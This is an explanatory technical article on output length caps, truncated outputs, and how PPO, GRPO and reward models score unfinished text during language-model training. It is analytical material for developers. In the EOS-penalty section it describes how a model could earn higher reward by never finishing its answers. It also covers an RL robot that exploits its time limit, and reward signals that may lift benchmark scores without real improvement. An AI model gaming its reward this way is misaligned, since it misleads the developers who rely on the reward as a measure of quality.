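# Length limits, truncated outputs and training reward in language models

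## How a language model stops writing and how reward trains it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It produces an output piece by piece in response to a prompt, and since nothing guarantees that the output will end, the people who run the model set a maximum length. Most outputs end well before the maximum. The software cuts off any that reach it, sometimes in the middle of a word or a calculation. A person who gets a cut-off answer can ask for the rest. Cut-off outputs are harder to handle in training, where developers improve a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring kind more frequent. Developers have to either score the cut-off outputs too or leave them out, and the choice can change the length and quality of the trained model's answers.

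### From one token to the next

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has produced so far. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same prompt can produce outputs of very different lengths.

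Developers add a special end-of-sequence token (EOS) to the vocabulary so that the model can end an output. Like any other token, EOS has a probability at every step, normally tiny in mid-sentence and larger once an answer looks complete. Jurafsky and Martin write the procedure as a loop that draws another token as long as the last one is not EOS. Generation also stops if it reaches the length cap, the maximum number of tokens the model may generate in one output. An output is finished if the model ends it with EOS and truncated if the cap stops it first. The truncation rate is the share of outputs that are truncated.

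The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. For a finished output, the last factor is the probability of EOS at that point. A truncated output has no EOS factor, because its last token is whichever one was generated when the output reached the cap.

Commercial services report how each response ended. Every response from Anthropic's Claude models carries a label, according to the company's developer guide *Stop reasons and fallback*. The label "end_turn" marks a natural end, and "max_tokens" marks a response that reached the cap. One sample request in the guide caps an explanation of quantum physics at 10 tokens, so the response will almost certainly be labeled "max_tokens". Other labels cover deliberate interruptions, such as a call to an outside tool or a stop phrase that the developer has chosen.

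### The output cap, the context window and the prompt limit

The length cap is different from the context window, which is the total number of prompt and output tokens the model can take into account at once. OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-6 Astra lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, a maximum input of 922,000 and a maximum output of 128,000. The maximum input and output add up to the context window, so even the longest permitted prompt leaves room for a full-length output.

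A model can fill its context window before it reaches its output limit. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for its current Claude models. A prompt of 950,000 tokens would therefore leave room for only 50,000 tokens of output. Anthropic has a separate label for responses that fill the window and advises developers to treat them as truncated.

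Many current models generate reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning counts towards these limits. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, it may run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The user does not see these tokens, but they take up space in the context window and OpenAI bills them as output. A model can therefore reach its output cap before it begins the visible answer.

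Software can also cut text from a prompt before the model reads it. *QLPO* (2026), a paper on training models towards shorter answers, limits prompts to 2,000 tokens and responses to 32,000. It shortens overlong prompts by "left truncation", which drops tokens from the beginning and keeps the end. The model then works on an incomplete question, though it may still finish its answer. Cutting the output instead removes the end of the answer and leaves the question intact. Here, "truncated" on its own refers to the output.

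### Why developers cap length

The most obvious reason to limit output length is cost. In its help pages, OpenAI recommends limiting length because customers pay per token and shorter responses arrive sooner. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, an output of the maximum length costs $6.40, not counting the prompt.

Memory is another reason to limit output length. The software that runs a model usually stores intermediate results for every token in the context so that it doesn't have to recompute them. These results take up more memory on the graphics processor (GPU) as the output grows, leaving less for other outputs.

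Training involves many more tokens. Each training step begins by generating a batch of outputs, which researchers call rollouts. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts per step and caps each rollout at 20,480 tokens. One step can therefore generate up to about 168 million tokens, and doubling the cap would double that maximum.

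Very long rollouts are rare, but a few can delay the whole batch, because in the usual synchronous setup the model cannot be updated until the last rollout is complete. *SortedRL* (2026) describes a batch of 512 in which 80% of the rollouts finished within 3,000 tokens, while 5% could run up to the limit. *BatchGen* (2026) examines traces with 256 rollouts spread over 16 GPUs. The last eight or fewer rollouts, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took up 30% to 80% of the generation time, and most of the GPUs were idle by then. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) found that generation took 64% to 82% of each training step, and that this share rose with the maximum response length.

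More hardware does not solve this problem. *TAILROLL* (2026) derives a lower bound on the time a batch needs. The bound is the total work divided by the number of engines (the copies of the model that generate text in parallel) or the time of the longest single rollout, whichever is greater. Suppose a batch holds 160 minutes of work for 16 engines, and one rollout takes 25 minutes. Evenly shared, the work would take 10 minutes, but the batch takes at least 25. With 32 engines, the evenly shared time falls to 5 minutes, but the batch still takes at least 25. A length cap is tempting because it directly limits the longest rollout.

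Other methods reduce the time lost to a high length cap. BatchGen spreads the last long rollouts over the idle GPUs, which saves 5% to 10% of generation time, and some systems let generation overlap with the other stages of training. A cap is still needed because some rollouts are needlessly long. *DAPO* reports that excessively long rollouts often contain gibberish and repeated words, and a model caught in a repetition may never produce EOS.

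Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the customary hard cap on output length is there to use infrastructure efficiently. A cap chosen for that reason may not match the limits the model will meet in use. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) trains a small mathematics model with a cap of 7,168 tokens and then evaluates it with a cap of 30,720. Whether a cap is part of the task or only saves computation matters for every method of scoring truncated outputs.

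The share of responses that reach the length limit varies between runs. In QLPO, no more than 0.1% did. In the comparison with the 7,168-token cap, rollout length depended heavily on the training method. After reinforcement learning, the model's rollouts averaged 3,813 tokens. When the same starting model learned instead to imitate the token probabilities of a teacher model that reasons at length, its rollouts reached the cap within ten training steps.

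### From a score to an update

Reinforcement learning on text repeats a cycle. The model generates outputs for a set of prompts, and each output receives a score. The training program compares each score with a baseline, then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs that scored above the baseline more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

The score ultimately comes from people or from a program. People typically compare two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. They are too slow to judge every rollout of a long training run, so developers collect these comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any text a numerical score. When a task has a checkable answer, a program called a verifier can score the output without human judgement by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. DAPO uses a simple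 verifier that gives 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one and −1 otherwise.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, reduces the update to one line:

change in parameters ∝ Ψ × (direction that makes the token more likely)

Ψ measures how good the outcome was. A positive Ψ makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely. The raw reward is a poor choice for Ψ because 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and disappointing on an easy one. Training programs therefore use the advantage, which is how far the rollout's reward is above or below a baseline. The main algorithms differ largely in how they get the baseline.

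Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older of the two algorithms that matter most here, learns its baseline. It trains a value function alongside the model, usually another copy of the model, to estimate at each token the reward the rollout will eventually earn. In an illustration from Lambert, a rollout ends with a reward of 0.73, and the value function's estimate rises from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last, so the advantage falls from 0.28 to zero. The early tokens get credit because the outcome was better than expected, and the last token gets none because the estimate is correct by then. PPO also limits the size of each step. With a common setting, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20% since the rollout was sampled.

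Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, keeps the limit on step size but drops the value function, and with it the memory for an extra model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group itself as the baseline. If the group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

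that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

If a group of four finished outputs to one arithmetic problem has two right answers and two wrong ones, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Output | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
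|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | right | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

DAPO's scores of 1 and −1 would give the same advantages, since the formula removes both the level and the scale of the rewards. What counts is the composition of the group. If only output 1 were right, its advantage would be 1.73 and each of the wrong ones would have −0.58. If all four were right, every reward would equal the mean and the group would teach the model nothing. (The formula would then divide zero by zero; in practice programs add a tiny constant to the denominator.)

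GRPO applies a rollout's advantage equally to each of its tokens, including the EOS that ends a finished output, so the update affects where the model stops as well as what it writes. *Cliff* (2026) works out the effect on length. Every token in a finished rollout except the single EOS continues the text, so when the advantages are added up over the group, GRPO pushes towards longer outputs only if the right ones are longer on average than the wrong ones. If the two right answers above had 300 and 500 tokens and the two wrong ones 400 and 800, GRPO would push towards shorter outputs.

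Now suppose the cap had stopped output 4 halfway through a multiplication. The verifier may find no final answer to check, and a reward model that normally gives its score at EOS has no EOS to score. The developers still have to assign r₄ a value or leave the output out of the calculation. Any value they assign enters the mean and the standard deviation, so it alters the advantages of the three outputs that did finish. They have to make this choice without knowing whether the next few hundred tokens would have contained the right answer.

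## An output that ended and an output that was cut off

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) prints three outputs from the same small model, Qwen3-8B, on the competition problem of finding the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One output reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another contained an arithmetic error, rejected 97 and ended with 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was testing small primes one by one and had reached 43 when it hit the cap of 4,096 tokens. With a higher cap, it might have reached 97 or made an error. The paper therefore records three outcomes (correct, incorrect and unfinished) and treats the eventual correctness of an unfinished output as unobserved.

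### Termination and truncation

Reinforcement learning researchers dealt with interrupted attempts long before language models, mostly in games and simulated robots. They call one attempt at a task an episode and the program that makes it an agent. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a guide to a widely used software library, defines two ways for an episode to end. Termination means the episode reached a final state defined by the task, such as a goal or a fall. Truncation means something outside the task stopped the episode, usually a time limit that keeps an agent from wandering forever. If the time limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts exactly one minute, reaching it counts as termination.

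*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes termination for a language model as producing EOS. The length of an episode therefore depends on the model's behaviour, and a model can avoid the cap by stopping sooner, whether or not it has given a good answer.

In the older vocabulary, an output that the cap stops counts as a truncation only if the cap is not part of the task. Length alone may not show whether the cap stopped an output. An output of exactly 4,096 tokens under a 4,096-token cap could have EOS as its last token, and the records that Jiang and colleagues used do not distinguish that case from a cutoff.

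### Time limits that belong to the task

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues work out how a training program should treat each kind of limit. They focus mainly on algorithms with a value function, the running estimate of future reward that PPO uses as its baseline. After each step, the program moves its estimate for the current state towards a target. The target is r + γv̂(s′), where r is the reward just received, v̂(s′) is the estimate for the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Using one estimate to correct another in this way is called bootstrapping.

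| What happened at this step | Target if the limit belongs to the task | Target if the limit exists only for training |
|---|---|---|
| The episode reached a true ending | r | r |
| The time limit stopped the episode | r | r + γ v̂(s′) |
| The episode continued | r + γ v̂(s′, time left) | r + γ v̂(s′) |

Suppose the limit stops an episode when v̂(s′) is 0.7, r is 0 and γ is 1. The target is 0 if the limit is part of the task, because no further reward can come, but 0.7 if the limit exists only for training, because the agent could still have expected that reward.

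When a time limit is part of the task, the agent's input should also include the remaining time, because the best action can depend on it. Pardo and colleagues show this with a small game in which waiting gives a reward of 0, jumping gives 1, and each step after the jump gives -1. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment. An agent that doesn't know how much time remains can't do this, and the best it can do is never jump.

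In another experiment, an agent moved around a grid with two goals, one with a reward of 50 and the other with a reward of 20. Each move reduced the reward by 1, and every episode stopped after three steps. An agent that could see how many steps remained learned to walk to the nearest goal if there was time and otherwise to stay put. An agent trained with bootstrapping at the cutoff instead learned to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere, which is the best plan with unlimited time. An agent with neither always set off for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.

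A simulated one-legged robot showed a similar contrast. With a clock and a 300-step limit, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained distance, and the fall would come only after the end, but the move is useless for a robot that has to keep going. With bootstrapping, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps from training episodes of only 200.

Programmers often miss the difference. Earlier versions of Farama's library marked every ending with the same signal, "done", and noted in a separate field whether a time limit had caused it. Many programmers did not know about that field, so their training programs used r alone as the target at every ending. In July 2022, Farama checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a standard value-based algorithm, and only one handled time limits correctly. The library now has separate signals for termination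 and truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives corrected code that leaves the next state's value out of the target at termination and keeps it at truncation. Newer software such as *rl-triton* (2026) also separates the two signals.

### Bootstrapping on text

PPO has a value function, so it can bootstrap when a limit interrupts an output. ByteDance's *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this to avoid waiting for long outputs to finish. Outputs may run to about 24,000 tokens, but the program pauses generation and updates the model after every 8,000. Unfinished outputs stay in the batch and continue at the next training step.

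To calculate advantages at the pause, the program needs the value of the next state, which the model has not generated yet. The method assumes that one more token would leave the value unchanged. With γ = 1 and no reward until the end, the advantage of the last token before the pause is then 0 + V − V = 0, so the interruption itself adds no reward or penalty. Advantages close to the pause are noisy, and the method can leave those tokens out. It trains the value function only on finished outputs, which have actual rewards. ByteDance reports a score of 62 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 60 for the earlier method VAPO, and 60% less training time than the previous best method.

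GRPO has no value estimate to put into the target. It is a Monte Carlo method, so it learns from the total reward of each episode. Pardo and colleagues note that such methods cannot pass false value estimates from one state to another, although without a clock they still fail at games like the one with the late jump. But they need the total reward, which a truncated output does not yet have when the cap exists only to save computation.

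*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in practice, GRPO programs typically give a truncated output a reward of 0 because it has no final answer, even if the complete output would have been correct. Zero is the right reward when the length limit is part of the task. If a developer chose the limit to save computation, giving a reward of 0 still trains the model for a task with that limit, whether or not the developer intended it.

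A closer equivalent of bootstrapping would be to reward a truncated output with its estimated chance of ending correctly. In the earlier group of four outputs, two were right, one was wrong and one was cut off in the middle of a multiplication. A reward of 0 for the truncated output gives it an advantage of −1, the same as the wrong answer. If its chance of success were 0.5, a reward of 0.5 would give it an advantage of −0.30, while the wrong answer would have −1.51 and the right ones 0.90 each. The estimate is hard to get, though. A value function would need the extra memory that GRPO avoids, and sampling several continuations of the unfinished output would use up tokens that the cap saves. So the distinction between finished and truncated outputs does apply to GRPO, but there it affects the choice of reward or of which outputs to include.

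### A cap that the model cannot see

*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the cap part of the task by treating the token budget as the problem's fixed horizon, and it gives earlier solutions more value. This fits a model that will be used under the same budget, but fits poorly when developers test with a much higher cap than they used in training, as in the strong-to-weak comparison described earlier.

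If the cap does belong to the task, the argument about clocks suggests that the model's input should include the number of tokens remaining. Pardo and colleagues allow an exception when the limit never changes, because elapsed time is then enough and an agent can keep track of that itself. A language model's input contains everything it has written so far, so in principle it can learn where a fixed cap lies even if the prompt doesn't mention it. It can't do this if the cap varies between requests.

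Models seem to pick up unstated length limits. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) discusses models that have a context window of 262,144 tokens but almost never produce reasoning longer than 16,000. According to the paper, their developers probably trained them on outputs up to that length. This is a guess based on the lengths, since developers rarely publish such caps.

Habitually writing to a certain length is different from pacing an answer to fit a stated limit. In an experiment in *Engagement Process* (2026), a model trained with an 8,000-token cap and rewarded only for correctness got 78.6% of mathematics problems right when the requested budget was 1,000 tokens, but only 28.4% of its answers were both correct and within the budget. Another model, rewarded only for correct answers within the requested budget, scored 73.3% on the same measure. Training under a cap therefore did not teach the first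 model to follow a stated limit. The test does not show how well that model had adapted to its own cap, because the requested budget was an eighth of the cap.

Developers can also show the model its limit. *BudgetThinker* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward that falls as an output's length moves away from a specified budget. Anthropic's *Context windows* says that some Claude models receive an update on their remaining context after each tool call. In Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the model gets a running countdown for a whole job, which may span many requests. The countdown is advisory, and a separate hard cap still limits each request.

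### What a truncated length reveals

The recorded length of a truncated output is the length at which generation stopped, which is only a lower bound on the length of the full output. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. A program's running time is right-censored in the same way when researchers abort the program after an hour, as in the solver experiments of *Too much information* (2022).

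Suppose ten outputs have a cap of 8,000 tokens. Six end on their own, at 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens, and the cap stops the other four. The finished outputs average 4,500 tokens, but this leaves out the longest ones. Counting the four as 8,000 each gives an average of 5,900, which is still below the true mean. If all four would have ended at 9,000, the mean would be 6,300, and if they would have run to 30,000, it would be 14,700. The median lies between 6,000 and 7,000 wherever the four would have ended.

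Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length under a Context Window*, proposes the Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard tool in medical statistics. It estimates the share of outputs that end by length L as

F(L) = 1 − product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all observed ending lengths up to L

where dᵢ is the number of outputs that end at length i and nᵢ is the number still running just before it. A truncated output counts among those still running until its cut and then drops out of the calculation.

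For the ten outputs above, the estimate equals the share still running, so it adds no information. After 7,000 tokens, for example, the factors 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and so on multiply to 4/10. There is no data beyond 8,000 tokens. When every output has the same cap, no statistical method can recover the missing lengths without further assumptions.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate becomes useful when the room for the output varies, for example because prompt and output share a window. Suppose three of five outputs end at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, the fourth is cut off at 3,000 because its prompt is long, and the fifth is cut off at 8,000. The Kaplan-Meier factors are 4/5, 2/3 and 1/2, so an estimated 73% of outputs end by 6,000 tokens. Ignoring the truncated outputs would give 100%, and counting each cut as an ending would give 80%. The estimate assumes that the output cut off at 3,000 tokens would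 have continued like the others still running at that point.

Nagpal tested this by imposing a shared 512-token window on conversations whose full lengths he already had. In the full data, 49.1% of replies were no longer than 256 tokens. On the test set, ignoring truncated replies gave an estimate of 65.3% for this share, counting cuts as endings gave 59.8%, and Kaplan-Meier gave 46.6%. Kaplan-Meier assumes that the position of the cut is unrelated to how long the output would have been. If long prompts tend to get long answers, that assumption fails and the method will underestimate output length.

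Correctness is censored as well. If four of the six finished outputs in the first example are right, accuracy among finished outputs is 67%, but accuracy over all ten could be from 40% to 80% once the other four end. Assuming 67% for those four would be risky. Jiang and colleagues studied ten model configurations on 2,787 mathematics questions and estimated how fast unfinished outputs turn into right and wrong answers, up to the cap. In every configuration, the rate of right answers rose early and then fell. In several, including both Qwen3 models, wrong answers eventually came faster than right ones.

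### Four difficult cases

*PAEC* (2026), a paper on a training method for reasoning models, capped outputs at 3,072 tokens because of limited computing resources, and about a tenth of them were truncated at the start of training. *PAEC* notes that a verifier cannot reliably give a positive reward without a final answer, however useful the reasoning. A proof might be cut off just before the line with its answer, for example. If the cap only saves computation, a score of 0 is badly wrong, because a good value estimate for the proof would be close to 1. The score is fair for the result if users will face the same cap, since they would get no answer, but GRPO would still lower the probability of every sound step along with the slow ones.

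If an output is stuck in endless repetition, the purpose of the cap hardly matters, because more tokens would not help and a good value estimate would be near 0 anyway. Such outputs can make up most of the truncated ones when the cap is very high. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), 25 of the 31 truncated outputs ended in exact repetition. Endless repetition also complicates length statistics, because an output that never produces EOS has no full length to estimate.

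An output may also state its answer and reach the cap while checking it. Its length is censored, but its answer can still be read. The model might have changed that answer if it had continued. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) found correct answers in 31.8% of truncated outputs on school mathematics problems with a 512-token cap.

Agents that work over several turns can run out of turns even when each output is finished. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that use up their turns by repeating a few useless actions, much like repetition in text. Other agents run out before they have finished the task. In a tool-use experiment in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025), the agent had 10 turns in training, to keep episodes short, and up to 60 in testing, where it also had more requests to fulfil. An agent stopped after its tenth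 turn in training might have completed the request if it had been allowed to continue. But if the limit also applies in actual use, as when a company ends every support chat after ten turns, an agent that needs an eleventh has failed.

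## How reward models score unfinished text

A typical reward model scores an output at its end-of-sequence (EOS) token. A truncated output has no EOS token, so the training program has to score it another way. One long-standing solution is to ignore the reward model and give every truncated output the same low score.

### Where the score comes from

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuild one from OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts. They give the copy a new final layer that produces a single number at each position instead of a probability for every possible next token, so a summary of 30 tokens yields 30 numbers. The program uses only the number at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token as the score of the whole summary.

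Training uses the same position. Each example is a post with two summaries, one of which a person preferred. The program takes the number at the EOS of each and calculates

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ turns the difference into a probability that a person would choose the first summary. If the preferred summary scores 1.2 and the other 0.2, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The numbers at earlier positions do not appear in the formula, so nothing pushes them towards any particular value. They still change during training, because all positions share the same parameters, but only as a side effect.

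The formula also doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the differences between them, and therefore the loss, unchanged. After training, Huang and colleagues shift the scores so that the human-written reference summaries average 0. Without a step like this, a fixed penalty of −1 could be lower or higher than almost every score.

They print the numbers for a summary that begins "Been with GF for 5" and ends "leave me alone?". The table shows some of them:

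| Token | Be | with | for | … | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number | −4.87 | −5.85 | −7.04 | … | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

This summary scores 0.65. Almost all the other scores are negative, and Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with every reward model and summarizing model they examined.

This kind of model processes text from left to right, so the number at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The table therefore also shows what the reward model would return for a truncated summary if the program took the last number. A summary cut just before the question mark would get −1.83, and one cut after "leave" would get −4.63. Training never tied these numbers to completeness or quality, so the rise over the last few tokens does not necessarily mean that the summary is nearly complete. Another reward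 model could produce high numbers at the same positions.

A program can accidentally use a reward model's score at a token other than the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Huang and colleagues' code locates EOS by finding the first padding token (filler that brings all texts in a batch to the same length) and stepping back by one. An output that fills all the available space has no padding after it, so the code takes the score at the last token, whether or not that token is EOS. Their PPO program then discards the score if the token is not EOS. Without that check, it would train the language model on a meaningless score.

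PPO trains its value function at every position. Huang and colleagues start it as a copy of the reward model, so at first it produces the same mostly negative numbers. With training, it becomes much like a reward model for partial text, but its estimate also accounts for how the current model would probably write the rest of the output.

### The EOS penalty

The fixed low score is older than the use of EOS to trigger it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles and Reddit posts. Story continuations were 24 tokens long, and the program cut them at a period between tokens 16 and 24. Summaries could be up to 75 tokens long, and the program cut them at a line break between tokens 55 and 75. In reinforcement learning, outputs without the required period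 or line break in that range got a fixed score of −1.

Ziegler and colleagues call the period rule a crude approximation of the end of a sentence, meant to make comparisons easier for human raters. They applied both rules to the raters' samples too, drawing new samples until one had a period or line break in the permitted range. The reward model therefore learned only from texts that ended at a period or line break, and its scores for other texts would have been unreliable. The rules also penalized some text that wasn't too long. For example, a summary that reached its natural end at token 40 would get −1 unless another line break followed in the permitted range.

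OpenAI's next summarization paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), defines the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. An episode ends when the model produces EOS, and the reward model scores only whole summaries. Because the limit is part of the task, an unfinished summary deserves a low score.

Many later descriptions of the EOS penalty go back to this project, but its account of the penalty is partly a reconstruction. Huang and colleagues noticed that summaries from OpenAI's released model always had fewer than 48 tokens and ended with EOS. They suspected a three-step procedure: sample exactly 48 tokens, even if EOS comes earlier; replace everything after the first EOS with padding; and, if there is no EOS, replace the reward model's score with −1. They cite lines in OpenAI's published code for the first two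 steps and infer the −1 from earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues.

| Work | Maximum output | Required ending | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, stories | 24 tokens | period between tokens 16 and 24 | −1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 75 tokens | line break between tokens 55 and 75 | −1 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 48 tokens | EOS | −1, according to Huang and colleagues' inference |
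| Huang and colleagues | 53 tokens | EOS | −1 |

The reproduction's 53-token limit corresponds to the original 48, because the newer model divides text into tokens differently. Huang and colleagues call the penalty the "EOS trick" and give two reasons for it: it replaces an undefined score with a defined one, and it encourages concise writing.

The penalty can only work if the model sometimes produces EOS. Many programs also use the EOS token as padding, to avoid defining another token. Huang and colleagues advise against this because the supervised training that comes before reinforcement learning ignores padding. It would therefore ignore the real EOS too, and the model would not learn to end a summary. Such a model often keeps writing until it reaches the cap. If all its outputs get −1, it has no examples in which stopping earns a higher reward. With separate tokens for EOS and padding,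 the reproduction's final models always learned to end their summaries.

Other PPO programs set the penalty much lower, such as at −10, for answers of up to 1,024 tokens and with unnormalized reward scores. Training with verifiers usually gives a missing answer a reward of 0 instead.

### How large the penalty is

The effect of a −1 penalty depends on the scores that finished outputs get. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards so that the starting model's outputs had a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty was one standard deviation below average. If the scores followed a normal curve, about 16% of outputs with a proper ending would have scored lower.

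A penalty of −1 was milder in the reproduction, where the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 1.4 to 1.9 depending on the size of the reward model. The penalty was therefore only about half to three quarters of a standard deviation below the average reference summary. In one example from Huang and colleagues, their largest reward model gave −3.42 to a finished summary by a model trained without reinforcement learning and −1.66 to the human-written reference for the same post. Both summaries would have received a higher score, −1, if they had lacked an EOS token.

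A model whose finished summaries usually score around −3.4 could therefore get a higher reward by never finishing. PPO would assign a positive advantage to an output that reached the cap, because −1 is higher than the value function's estimate. This did not become a lasting problem in the reproduction, where the trained models reliably ended their summaries. In the same example, a PPO-trained model's summary scored 2.87, far above the −1 penalty. But the problem could arise early in training or on prompts where all of a model's finished answers score badly.

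A penalty of −10 closes this loophole for any reward model with scores in that range, but it makes long answers riskier. Suppose a summary would score 0.5 if it ended now and 1.5 with another sentence, which may or may not fit under the cap. With a penalty of −1, writing the sentence raises the average score if the chance of finishing in time is above 60%. With a penalty of −10, the chance must be above 91%. Training reinforces whichever habit scores better on average, so a larger penalty favours stopping earlier, even though the model does not make this calculation.

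A large penalty can also shrink the differences between the advantages of finished outputs. Huang and colleagues, like many others who use PPO, rescale the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rough estimate of the effect can treat each output's score as its advantage. If finished outputs have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of the batch is truncated, a penalty of −1 leaves the standard deviation of the whole batch at about 1. A penalty of −10 raises it to 2.4, so rescaling shrinks the difference between a good and a mediocre finished answer to about 42% of its original size. The effect gets smaller as truncated outputs become rarer.

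Some caution near the length limit is useful if users will face the same limit, because an unfinished answer may be worth little to them. If the limit only saves computation during training, the same caution cuts sentences that users would have had room for, and a larger penalty for truncation cuts more.

### Judging a response by its beginning

Instead of applying a fixed penalty, the reward model can score the text that is there. This would be reasonable if the first part of a response usually showed how good the whole would be. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, present evidence that it often does. They cut both responses in each pair of a preference dataset down to the first part and trained reward models on the result. They tested these models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

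| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Training on the first half of each response gave about the same accuracy as training on full responses for three of the four datasets, and higher accuracy for RLHFlow. Training on only the first third gave lower accuracy for all four. People wrote the responses in SHP, so the result is not limited to machine-written text.

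The totals combine large gains in some categories with large losses in others. With the Skywork data, using only the first 40% of each response instead of the full text lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised it on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%. The gain for RLHFlow at 50% came almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, while the other three categories moved by at most 2.5 points. Each setting has only one figure, so it is hard to know how much of this would recur in a second run. The safest conclusion is that half a response contains much of the information that these reward models learn to use.

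Qi and colleagues also shortened the responses in the training data for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with a fixed set of answers, correcting for length. The starting model won 21.5% of these comparisons. Training on full responses raised this to 24.9%, on the first half to 25.2%, and on the first third to 23.5%. Training on only the first quarter lowered it slightly, to 21.1%.

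These experiments shortened both responses in a pair by the same proportion, whereas a length cap cuts only long responses. They also trained reward models on partial text and tested them on complete text, which is the reverse of using an ordinary reward model on a truncated output. A reward model trained on halves might even be worse at detecting a missing ending, because the preferred and rejected responses both stopped abruptly, so abruptness could not help distinguish them.

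How well a reward model can judge unfinished text also depends on where the answer appears. In an example from Qi and colleagues, which asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, each response states its answer in the first sentence and then explains it, so the first sentence is enough to pick the better response. When a model reasons before answering, the answer comes at the end, so truncation removes it. Qi and colleagues also warn that training on the beginnings of responses may improve benchmark results while moving a model further from what people value.

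DPO also offers a way to score partial text directly. A DPO-trained model has an implicit reward for any text, which is

r = β log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

where β is a constant. The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum with one term for each token. The program can stop adding at any position and still have a defined score. Qi and colleagues applied this to the openings of responses. Agreement with the recorded preferences rose as they included more of each response, but it was already well above chance for fairly short openings.

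A model that gives a score at every position may be less accurate at the final one. Huang and colleagues found that DPO's implicit rewards predicted human choices less accurately than ordinary reward models trained on the same summaries in the same order, at all three model sizes they tested. They suspect this is partly because DPO trains on all tokens, while an ordinary reward model's training concentrates on EOS.

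### When length raises the score

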